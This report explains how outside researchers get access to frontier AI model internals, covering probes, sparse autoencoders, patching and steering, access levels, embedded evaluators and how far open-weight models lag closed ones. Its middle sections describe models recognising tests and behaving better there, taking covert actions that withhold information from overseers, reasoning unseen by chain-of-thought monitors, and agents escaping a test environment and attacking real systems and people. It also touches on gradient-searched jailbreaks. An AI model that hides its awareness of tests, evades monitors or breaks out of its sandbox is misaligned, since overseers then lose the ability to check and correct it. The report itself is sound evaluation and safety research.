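# Outside researchers' access to the internals of frontier AI models

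## What model internals are and who can study them

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers until its predictions fit a large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions, reason through problems and use software. Nobody writes down the rules it uses to reach an answer. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover those rules by explaining a model's behaviour from the numbers inside it. This matters for safety because a model may give a false answer while the correct information is present inside it, or behave better because it detects that it is being tested, and its text may not reveal either.

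Interpretability research requires access to a model's *internals*, everything inside the model that its ordinary outputs do not show. Some models are *open-weight*, so anyone can download them and study their internals. But for most *frontier models* (the most capable at a given time), companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keep the internals on their own servers and sell only the use of the model. Outsiders can study those internals only if the company cooperates, either voluntarily or because a law compels it.

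### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, which pass text such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" through a stack of similar layers.

1. The software cuts the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, give the example of "computation", which may become "com", "put" and "ation". The model then replaces each token with a list of several thousand numbers, taken from a table that it learned in training.
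2. Each layer updates these lists in two moves. *Attention* carries information between positions: for every token, the layer computes how relevant each earlier token is and adds in a weighted mix of what those positions hold, so that the list at "Tower" comes to include something about "Eiffel". A small network of artificial neurons then works on each position separately, and may add the association with Paris. Both moves add to the list without overwriting it. Researchers call the running total the *residual stream*.
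3. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list at the final position by one more matrix. The result is a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. "Paris" should score high here, "Rome" lower and "spoon" very low.
4. A formula turns the logits into probabilities. For a token with logit *z*, the probability is exp(*z*/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens, where *T*, the "temperature", sets how random the choice will be. The software picks a token, appends it to the prompt and runs the whole process again.

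The *weights* are the learned table and matrices in these steps. They stay the same for every prompt, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The *activations* are the intermediate numbers the model computes for this prompt, and they are lost unless someone saves them.

*Gradients* measure how much a small change in each weight or activation would change a chosen output, such as the logit for "Paris". They are computed by working backwards through the model's calculation from that output. Training also depends on gradients. The developer measures the error in the model's predictions, uses gradients to shift each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this a vast number of times. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training.

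Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This *chain of thought* is text made of tokens, like any other output, so someone can learn a good deal about a model by reading it without seeing any of the model's internals. Companies often withhold the raw version from customers.

### Four methods and what they need

The simplest way to read a property from activations is to train a *probe*. To detect lying, for example, a researcher collects replies already labelled honest or dishonest, runs each through the model and saves the activations at a chosen layer. A small classifier then learns which combination of activations separates the two groups, and the researcher tests it on examples held back from training. The probe can be far smaller than the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained lie detectors with between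 1,200 and 30,000 adjustable numbers on language models with up to 72 billion, using 100 to 3,000 queries per model. However, a probe can learn anything that correlates with the label. If the dishonest examples happen to be about finance, it may have learned to detect finance instead of lying. Even a probe that does track lying doesn't show that the model uses that information.

A probe also finds only what the researcher thought to label. *Sparse autoencoders* can find concepts nobody labelled. They are based on the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is a pattern spread over many neurons. The researcher trains a second network to rewrite each list of activations as a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero, and then to rebuild the original from it. The training penalises the error in the rebuilt list and the size of the entries in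 the longer one. Ideally, each entry, or *feature*, represents something a person can name, which the researcher identifies by reading the passages in which the feature is most active. The rebuilt list always loses some of the original, and nobody knows in advance whether the missing part matters.

This method needs much more data than a probe, commonly hundreds of millions or billions of tokens. At 8,000 numbers per token and two bytes per number, one billion tokens produce 16 terabytes of activations from a single layer. Sending that much data over the internet is impractical, so the training has to run close to the model. At least part of the training also has to be repeated when the developer moves to a checkpoint that differs much from the last.

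Neither method establishes cause when used only to read activations. To test for cause, researchers use *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. The researcher first runs the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves its activations. The second prompt should line up with the first token for token as far as possible. "The Trevi Fountain is in the city of", which leads the model to "Rome", is one example. The researcher then runs the Trevi prompt again, but overwrites the activations at one layer and one position with those saved from the Eiffel run. If "Paris" now scores above "Rome", that spot carries the information about where the landmark is. Testing every spot for a ten-token prompt in an 80-layer model takes 800 runs. Researchers can instead estimate all 800 effects from two forward runs and one backward run by multiplying each difference in activations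 by the matching gradient, with some loss of accuracy.

*Steering* also involves changing activations, but its purpose is to shift the model's behaviour. The researcher averages the activations over prompts that show some trait, such as honesty, and subtracts the average over prompts that show its opposite. The difference is a direction in the space of activations. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations at every token as the model generates text should push the model towards the trait. Too large a multiple produces gibberish, so the researcher has to find one that changes the behaviour but leaves the model otherwise competent.

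| Method | Reading activations | Writing activations | Gradients through the model | Copy of the weights | Data | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a probe | Yes | No | No | No | Hundreds or thousands of labelled examples | Low |
| Sparse autoencoder | Yes, in bulk | Only to test what a feature does | No | No | A very large sample of text, ideally like the text the model handles | High |
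| Swapping activations between runs | Yes | Yes | Optional, as a shortcut | No | Matched pairs of prompts | One run per spot, far less with gradients |
| Steering | Yes, to find the direction | Yes, at every token | No | No | Two contrasting sets of prompts | Low |

All four methods in the table need the model to run, but none requires the researcher to hold its weights. Some don't require the researcher to see the activations either. Bucknall and Trager point out that code can train a probe on activations without displaying them, and that a researcher can zero out part of a model, a test known as *ablation*, without knowing what was there before. None of the four methods requires the developer's training data.

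Some analyses are possible only with a model's weights and training records, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a paper on investigating AI systems after something has gone wrong. These include comparing two sets of weights number by number and tracing a behaviour back to the examples that taught it. An outsider who can probe a finished model may be able to show that it deceives but have no way to find out where the deception came from.

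In practice, interpretability researchers have studied models whose internals they could access. Bucknall and Trager examined 66 AI safety papers from 2020 to early 2023, 25 of them on interpretability. Of those 25, fourteen studied models built by the researchers or their employers, nine studied open models, and two combined several kinds of access. None relied solely on an API, the interface through which software sends a model inputs and receives its outputs. The sample leans towards industry because the search started from the publications of five AI organisations, but commercial APIs at the time offered little that an interpretability researcher could have used.

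### Levels of access

Discussions of access usually place it on a scale from *black-box*, where an outsider can only send inputs and see outputs, to *white-box*, where the outsider can read and alter internals. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the levels in between and, more usefully, separates three things that announcements often conflate: access to the model, information about the model, and time.

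In this scheme, "black-box" model access includes more than the name suggests. An evaluator with black-box access may query early checkpoints, read the raw chain of thought, switch off the filters that screen inputs and outputs, and test a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. Grey-box access adds logits, some view of activations, and *fine-tuning* (further training on the evaluator's own examples). White-box access covers gradients, full reading and writing of activations, and fine-tuning towards any objective the evaluator specifies.

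At the minimal level of information, the company lists the topics it excluded from training and the safeguards it has in place. At the comprehensive level, it shares a detailed breakdown of the datasets, full internal test reports and transcripts. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that AI developers can sign, treats 20 business days as an appropriate length for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

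Charnock and colleagues combine the three into access levels, which they match to the Code's wording:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information ("best practice").
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information ("the state of the art").
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information and more than 20 business days ("more innovative").

They consider AL2 within reach of frontier companies now. For interpretability, however, the important threshold is between AL2 and AL3. Their general description of grey-box access includes a view of activations, but their list of what a company must provide at AL2 includes only fine-tuning, control over sampling, probabilities of output tokens and the responses of safety filters. A company could therefore meet AL2 in full without giving researchers the access they need for any method in the table above. As of January 2026, they wrote,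 no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

The labels also vary between papers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" for an investigator who holds logs, prompts and records of what an AI agent did but cannot see inside the model. Goyal and colleagues replace the three colours with levels of access that run from the output to the logits, then the last hidden layer, then each earlier layer in turn. They also count the number of queries and the auditor's computing power as separate resources. That seems sensible, since permission to read activations is little use to someone who can make only a hundred queries.

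A developer can give outsiders white-box access without giving them a copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Outsiders can send code or instructions to a model that stays on the developer's servers, or they can work in a secure room on its premises. Both are forms of *structured access*, a term from Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022), which discusses how to release AI systems to users in general. Shevlane proposed that a developer could offer "controlled, arm's length interactions" with a system instead of the system itself, so that people could use its safe capabilities without getting the dangerous ones or modifying the model to remove the restrictions. Bucknall and Trager applied this idea to research, proposing special "research APIs" for trusted outsiders. Keeping the weights with the developer reduces the risk of theft but doesn't eliminate it,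 because someone who collects enough numbers from a model can reconstruct parts of it.

### Researchers, evaluators and regulators

"Outside access" can mean access for people with quite different jobs. An *independent researcher* chooses their own question, which may be one that no company has taken a position on, such as how models represent other people's beliefs or whether deception looks the same inside every model. An *evaluator* tests a claim that the developer makes or needs to make, such as that a model cannot help build a weapon or does not work covertly against its users. A *regulator* is a public authority that checks whether a company has obeyed the law. The same organisation may do more than one of these jobs, and its access depends on which one it is doing.

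Independent researchers usually have the least access to a frontier model. They get what any customer gets, sometimes with token probabilities or fine-tuning. They can do everything described above on open-weight models, which outsiders can inspect "in ways that closed release does not allow" (*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). Access limits affect what researchers study. Seven of the twelve researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed, all seven based in academia, said a lack of suitable access could determine whether a project happened.

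Evaluators' access has improved the most in 2026. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still described black-box access as typical of most third-party evaluations. Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* reports one exception, GPT-5, for which testers had secure access to early checkpoints. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the nonprofit METR test their most capable internal models with access to raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The taxonomy still counts this as black-box access, though customers could not use these models.

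By the autumn, companies were admitting *embedded evaluators*, members of outside organisations who work inside the developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in October. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, though NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported complaints that their access was much narrower than an employee's. One of the four, the interpretability company Goodfire, will analyse model internals, which goes beyond what Charnock and colleagues could find in January. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to an OpenAI description quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). METR's planned work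 at OpenAI includes "sampling relevant checkpoints", which shows evaluators a model's outputs but not its activations.

Regulators can have legal authority and still have little access to a model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the external regulator as the typical black-box investigator. They give the hypothetical example of a financial firm's AI assistant that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that built the model can check whether someone poisoned its training data, and the firm can search its logs. The regulator has only the harmful outputs, and must either ask for more information or build a substitute model and draw inferences from it.

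In 2026, OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models. Goyal and colleagues note that the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, which defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. In the only external investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

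OpenAI and Anthropic have given two government testing bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), several versions of their safety classifiers and details of how the safeguards work. Because both bodies got this access by agreement with the companies, this report counts them as evaluators, even though they are part of government.

### Four views and three tests

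People who accept all of this still disagree about which models outsiders need to study and who should decide who gets access. Some think outsiders must study frontier models directly, because weaker models may lack the behaviour that matters most. Others think open-weight models are enough, since researchers can use every method on them without anyone's permission. Some think developers should decide who gets access, because they know the systems and would suffer from a leak. Others think access should be a legal right, so that a company cannot turn away a researcher whose question it dislikes. These positions can be combined. For instance, someone can hold that outsiders need frontier models and that developers should choose the outsiders.

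Any arrangement for access has to be useful, secure and resistant to capture. To be useful, it must offer the operations that a method requires, on a model worth studying, with enough time and compute to finish. To be secure, it must keep both the weights and dangerous knowledge from getting out. *Capture* happens when a company under study comes to shape who studies it, what they ask or what they publish. Security and resistance to capture are hard to achieve together. For example, a locked room on company premises protects the weights well but lets the company decide who enters.

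## The view that outsiders must study frontier models directly

Some behaviour appears only in the most capable models, so researchers need those models to explain it. This was a common complaint among the researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed in 2023. One cited variable binding, in which a user tells a model that *x* and *y* stand for certain words and then uses *x* and *y* in their place. GPT-4 did this easily, but the large open models of the time struggled. The researcher doubted it was worth studying the mechanisms of a model that "can't actually do [the] thing that we're investigating". Open models can now do it, but the same difficulty recurs with each new ability.

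The interviewees were less sure how much interpretability would achieve once they had access. One was "fairly confident" that no existing line of interpretability work could support confident claims about safety. Evaluators could still learn plenty by prompting a model and reading its answers. In 2023, the case for giving outsiders access to the internals of frontier models rested mostly on possible future progress in interpretability.

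### Why outputs may not be enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made the first full argument that auditors need access to more than a model's outputs. Bucknall was a co-author, as were three members of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests frontier models for deception.

Proponents' central argument is that an auditor who can only query a model can show that a failure exists by producing one, but can't show that no failure exists, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and they are likely to miss a hidden trigger or any other failure they didn't think to look for.

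Casper and colleagues illustrate this with a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. An auditor who sees only outputs can only try examples and look for pandering, but one who also sees activations can train a probe to detect whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the probe fails, the model probably doesn't represent that information, which is better evidence against pandering than a run of clean examples. In a real audit, though, the probe will usually succeed, because a capable model almost always represents what the user has just told it, leaving open whether the model panders.

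Access to internals also helps auditors find failures. Gradients show which changes to a prompt would push a model towards a harmful answer, so software can search for such prompts much more efficiently than a person can by guessing. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running this search on an open model and then trying the resulting prompts on the closed models. Fine-tuning on a few examples can also bring back abilities that safety training had only suppressed.

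Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access, meaning training data, documentation and the company's own test results. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who, without such access, attributed a model's behaviour to its training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had never had that training.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes the more modest position that an informative audit requires at least black-box access. Black-box methods work on any kind of system and carry fewer risks than deeper access, and the paper leaves open when auditors need more. But it supports these methods partly by claiming that their results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee fails if a model can distinguish an audit from ordinary use, because it could behave differently in each.

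### Models that recognise tests

Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*. It is the basis of Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy post produced jointly with the auditing organisation AVERI. The argument runs as follows:

1. Frontier models increasingly recognise when they are in a test.
2. They don't always mention it, even in their chain of thought.
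3. Some behave better when they think they are in a test, so good behaviour there is weak evidence of how they will behave in use.
4. Activations can reveal recognition that the text does not, and steering can suppress it, which gives evaluators a second source of evidence.

AISI measured how often Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recognized that it was being tested and how often it said so. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* takes the results from the model's *system card*, the report a developer publishes with a new model. Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A model may stop mentioning its awareness of a test if that awareness makes no difference to its task, so the fall in disclosure doesn't prove concealment.

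Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3 to find out whether awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. They measured how often the model took *covert actions*, such as withholding or distorting information its overseers would want. When they removed reasoning about being in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, in a comparison with a higher starting rate, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is evidence that awareness was causing some of the good behaviour, because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves. Comparing runs that mention a test with runs that don't couldn't have shown this, as the two groups might differ in other ways.

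The o3 experiment required permission to write into the model's chain of thought, which ordinary black-box access doesn't allow, but it didn't require activations, gradients or weights. It therefore supports the third step of the argument but not the fourth. It also couldn't detect suspicions that the model never wrote down.

Anthropic looked for unwritten suspicions in Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card it published in April 2026. It used an *activation verbaliser* and probes built from contrasting sets of prompts. The verbaliser is an earlier version of the same model that Anthropic trained to take activations as input and describe them in words, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the card. Apollo Research reports that these tools found unverbalised awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model stated.

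These rates are inexact, and sources report different figures. Failure-First's analysis of the same card found awareness that only probing could detect in 7.6% of audit turns. A separate page of notes, also titled *Evaluation Awareness*, puts white-box awareness at about 29% of audit scenarios. The different units may explain part of the gap, because a scenario contains many turns and counts if even one of them is suspicious.

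The tools can also give wrong results. The verbaliser's output may be false, so Anthropic's researchers looked for concepts that appeared in it consistently across positions. Anthropic warns in the card that its emotion probes respond to emotion concepts that apply to any character in the text, not just to the model. A probe for tests could similarly respond to a prompt that merely discusses testing.

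Anthropic later used a method called Natural Language Autoencoders, which also produces written explanations of activations. According to Apollo Research, these explanations showed signs of unverbalised awareness 16% of the time. Because the methods differ, the higher figure doesn't show that models had become more aware.

Anthropic also used steering to suppress the internal representations linked to awareness. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes similar work on an earlier model. *Evaluation Awareness* reports that suppression made Mythos Preview more willing to cooperate with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from whoever deployed it. Suppression had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation, and the steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6.

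This result is awkward for Apollo Research, whose main concern is a deceptive model that behaves well only when tested. It could mean that Mythos Preview had little deception to hide, or that the steering left it partly aware of being tested. Other researchers could help determine which explanation is right by repeating the experiment with their own steering directions, but they would need write access to the model's activations.

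### Results from later in 2026

By November, Anthropic was scoring awareness more strictly. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the company's automated audits, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, against 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. Readers of the system card therefore know that awareness often mattered, but not whether it made the model look safer than it is.

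An outsider can measure part of this effect with ordinary access. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author spent a couple of days on the work and describes it as very tentative. It also covers only how models behave when they are told about a test. It is harder to measure from outside what a model suspects when nobody has told it anything.

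Awareness can also make behaviour worse. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Evaluators therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that every model is a little worse than it looks.

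XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI have since disagreed about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognized that they were being evaluated. These explanations have very different implications for safety, but both can produce identical outputs.

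Meanwhile the chain of thought, evaluators' main evidence that a model knows it is being tested, is becoming less informative. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that, in AISI's testing, many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One of their tests measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had reached about six minutes (凤凰网科技, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026). A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning about maths might also be able to work out that it is being tested without showing this in its text. OpenAI has acknowledged that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according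 to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

### Access parity

Apollo Research proposes *access parity* as a remedy. If a company's own evaluators relied on a certain kind of access, its external evaluators should get functionally equivalent access, unless the company can show that the external evaluators don't need it or that an alternative works as well. For instance, if Anthropic can suppress a model's awareness of tests, it could let outsiders do the same to a version on Anthropic's servers. Apollo Research suggests that governments could write access parity into their guidance on what counts as "state of the art" access under the EU's Code of Practice.

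Parity is hard for a company to dismiss as impractical, because its own staff have just used the same methods. But parity alone would require nothing from a company that never looks inside its models, and it might even discourage a company from starting. Apollo Research therefore also asks for a fixed minimum, including raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and intermediate activations. Both demands are for evaluators, and an academic with a question that no company evaluator has asked would gain nothing from parity.

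*Model access for third-parties*, an online essay from mid-2026, uses "parity" more broadly and argues that the gap between insiders and outsiders could grow quickly. Companies may use their best models internally for months before releasing them, or may never release them. Outsiders may also face stricter safeguards, high prices and limits on fine-tuning. As of late June, the most powerful internal models were not for sale to the public.

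The author argues that even a constant delay would matter more as AI progress accelerates. In one forecast the essay uses, the best internal model of February 2029 speeds up software research 84-fold, while a model three months older speeds it up only ninefold. The author thinks these numbers overstate the gap for outsiders, because many of them do other kinds of work.

The essay is mostly about using models to speed up research. One commenter pointed out that researchers who study models have different needs, including fine-tuning and access to internals. If their access is delayed, their findings describe a model the company has already moved beyond. Access also varies between evaluators. According to other commenters, OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual restrictions, while Apollo Research could use Anthropic's Fable only with strict filters on AI research. The company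 pilots of autumn 2026 have narrowed the gap for a few chosen organisations.

### Do outsiders need to do this work?

Most of the evidence from inside frontier models comes from the companies that built them.

| Experiment | Who ran it | Access it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Editing o3's reasoning | Apollo Research and OpenAI | Writing into the chain of thought |
| Probes on Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Reading activations |
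| Activation verbaliser | Anthropic | Reading activations, plus a version of the model to train |
| Suppressing awareness in Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Writing activations |
| Scoring Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts | Anthropic | Interpretability tools for every transcript |
| Telling Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark | peralice | Ordinary use of the model |
| Recreating Mythos 5's attack | Järviniemi and colleagues | The model's behaviour and reasoning |

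A sceptic could accept every result in the table and conclude only that companies should keep looking inside their models. Anthropic's own staff, for example, found the unverbalised awareness in Mythos Preview, and Anthropic published the finding.

Outsiders can do this kind of work when they have a model's internals. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B to separate test prompts from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their best probe scored 0.829. They then applied a probe that scored 0.816 to prompts from existing tests of deception. It classified 94% of the prompts in one test and all of those in another as test-like, but only 37% in a third. They used about 40 hours on one rented processor for the project. They warn that the results may not carry over to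 frontier models, where evaluation awareness may be more pronounced.

A better reason to involve outsiders is that a company decides what to measure and publish. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the 43% figure for Mythos 5.2, or work out from the system card how awareness changed the model's behaviour. Casper and colleagues point out that developers have strong incentives to limit outside access unless the law requires it. Apollo Research also has an interest, since it would be among the first to benefit from the access it recommends.

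None of these studies shows an outsider finding something in a frontier model's internals that the company's staff had missed. They are much stronger evidence for looking inside frontier models than for having outsiders do it, and the case for outsiders rests for now on the companies' conflict of interest. Auditing experiments, in which teams search for an objective deliberately hidden in a model, give better evidence of what an independent team gains from access to internals. A more direct test would be for an outside team to repeat Anthropic's steering experiment on Mythos Preview and publish the results whether or not they agree with the company's.

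## The view that open-weight models are enough

An outside team can run a similar steering experiment on a model it downloads, without Anthropic's help. No company can refuse the team access or ask it to cut a paragraph from the results. On this view, independent interpretability research can rely on open-weight models, and outsiders don't need to wait for access to closed ones.

Open weights also remain available. A company can retire a closed model or change the terms of access halfway through a project, but it can't take back weights that other people have copied. Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, treats this mainly as a danger. After people used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make child sexual abuse material, its developer had no practical way to recall it. But permanence helps research, because another team can repeat an experiment years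 later on exactly the same model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the open-weight developer Z.ai co-wrote, adds that outsiders can check a developer's claims against the model's behaviour.

Researchers still depend on companies to release weights and on governments to allow it. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against one. A ban on new releases would leave researchers with the models they already had, which would soon be out of date.

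### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models trail closed ones. It finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as a given open-weight model on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

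The gap depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and the gap will grow by a day each day until a better open model appears. The major open releases since 2024 that Raschka lists were between 64 and 175 days behind at launch, with no obvious trend.

The gap also depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of four months in general ability in the first part of 2026. For cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the gap at six to seven months in October, when the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored between OpenAI's best models of March and April. They warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since done better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi performed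 about as well as Mythos 5 on three simulated networks built for practising attacks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, about five months before Kimi's weights were released.

Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones, possibly because developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen.

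All these figures compare open models with closed models that outsiders can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a METR chart to estimate that Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones by an average of about five points on a capability index between late February and late September 2026. The published gaps therefore probably understate how far open models trail the models companies run internally.

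Interpretability researchers who want to know how models perform some task can usually wait the three to six months it takes for an open model to perform it, as they did with variable binding. But benchmark scores don't measure how a model performs a task. Different companies trained Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 on different data, so Kimi may reach the same score as Claude by other means or behave differently when it detects a test.

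### Running the largest models

Anyone can download the largest open models, but few academics can run them. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). At two bytes each, the parameters take up 5.6 terabytes. They would fill 70 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, leaving no room to process a prompt. Rounding each parameter to half a byte would cut the number of processors to about 18, but it would also slightly change the activations researchers want to study. In 2024, Bau put the practical limit for most academics at about 100 billion parameters.

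Researchers have mostly studied much smaller models. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, took 184 papers from an earlier survey of interpretability research and recorded the largest open-weight model in each. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%, although much better open models were available. These figures don't show how much of this is due to cost. Small models are also quicker to work with and may be enough for questions about basic mechanisms. But Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that engineering difficulty is part of the reason, and they built a service to remove that barrier.

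The *National Deep Inference Fabric* (NDIF), funded by the US National Science Foundation, keeps large open models running on shared hardware. Researchers write experiments for it with a software library called *NNsight*. One example uses the small model Llama 3.1 8B and the prompt "The truth is the":

1. The researcher writes a few lines of Python. One line sets three chosen neurons in layer 16 to the value 10 at the last token, and another marks the model's output to be saved. NNsight records these instructions without running them.
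2. NNsight turns the record into an *intervention graph*, a map of the researcher's operations and the places where they connect to the model's own calculation. A "getter" copies a value out of the model, and a "setter" puts a value in. The combined graph can't contain a loop. For instance, an experiment can't change layer 16 using a value from layer 40 of the same run, because layer 40 depends on layer 16.
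3. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, where the model is already loaded. A very large model is spread across many processors, but the researcher's code stays the same.
4. NDIF runs the prompt through the model and carries out each operation when the calculation reaches the matching point. Several researchers can share one copy of the model.
5. NDIF returns only the values that the researcher marked. In this example, they show that the model now continues the sentence with "lie" instead of "truth".

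Researchers can use the same procedure for probes, activation patching and steering, and to compute gradients or train additional networks. It saves time as well as hardware, because on an ordinary computing cluster each researcher has to load the model first, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that this wait grows almost in proportion to the model's size. They also compared NDIF with Petals, which spreads a model's layers across many participants' computers. The two were about equally fast at running prompts, but NDIF was much faster at interventions because it sends less data back and forth.

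NDIF lowers each researcher's cost of using large models, but somebody still has to pay for the hardware. Its developers use Llama 3.1 405B as their example of a very large model, and Kimi K3 is about seven times that size. A shared service also brings back a gatekeeper, because its operator chooses which models to load. But the operator has no product of its own to protect, and a researcher with enough hardware can run the same experiment elsewhere.

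Many useful studies don't need such hardware at all. Nguyen and colleagues needed only one rented processor for their evaluation-awareness probes.

### What a fully open model adds

Some developers release much more than weights. In September 2026, Ai2, the research institute that makes the Olmo models, described how the interpretability company Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour in Olmo 3 to individual training examples.

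The work concerned *preference training*, in which a developer gives a model pairs of responses to the same prompt, one labelled better and one worse, and adjusts the weights to favour the better kind. A dataset may contain hundreds of thousands of pairs, too many for anyone to work out by reading them how they will change the model. Goodfire developed a method for predicting, before the full training run, which behaviours a dataset will strengthen or weaken, and tested it on the public dataset used to train Olmo 3.

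Preference training had made Olmo 3 more capable overall, but also more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of this change to pairs of responses in the training data in which the preferred response encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it. The researchers could then alter the data and measure whether the problem shrank without losing the general improvement. They also found that the training had made Olmo 3 more willing to write fan fiction in which characters' flatulence kills the fish in a pond, a change nobody would have thought to test for.

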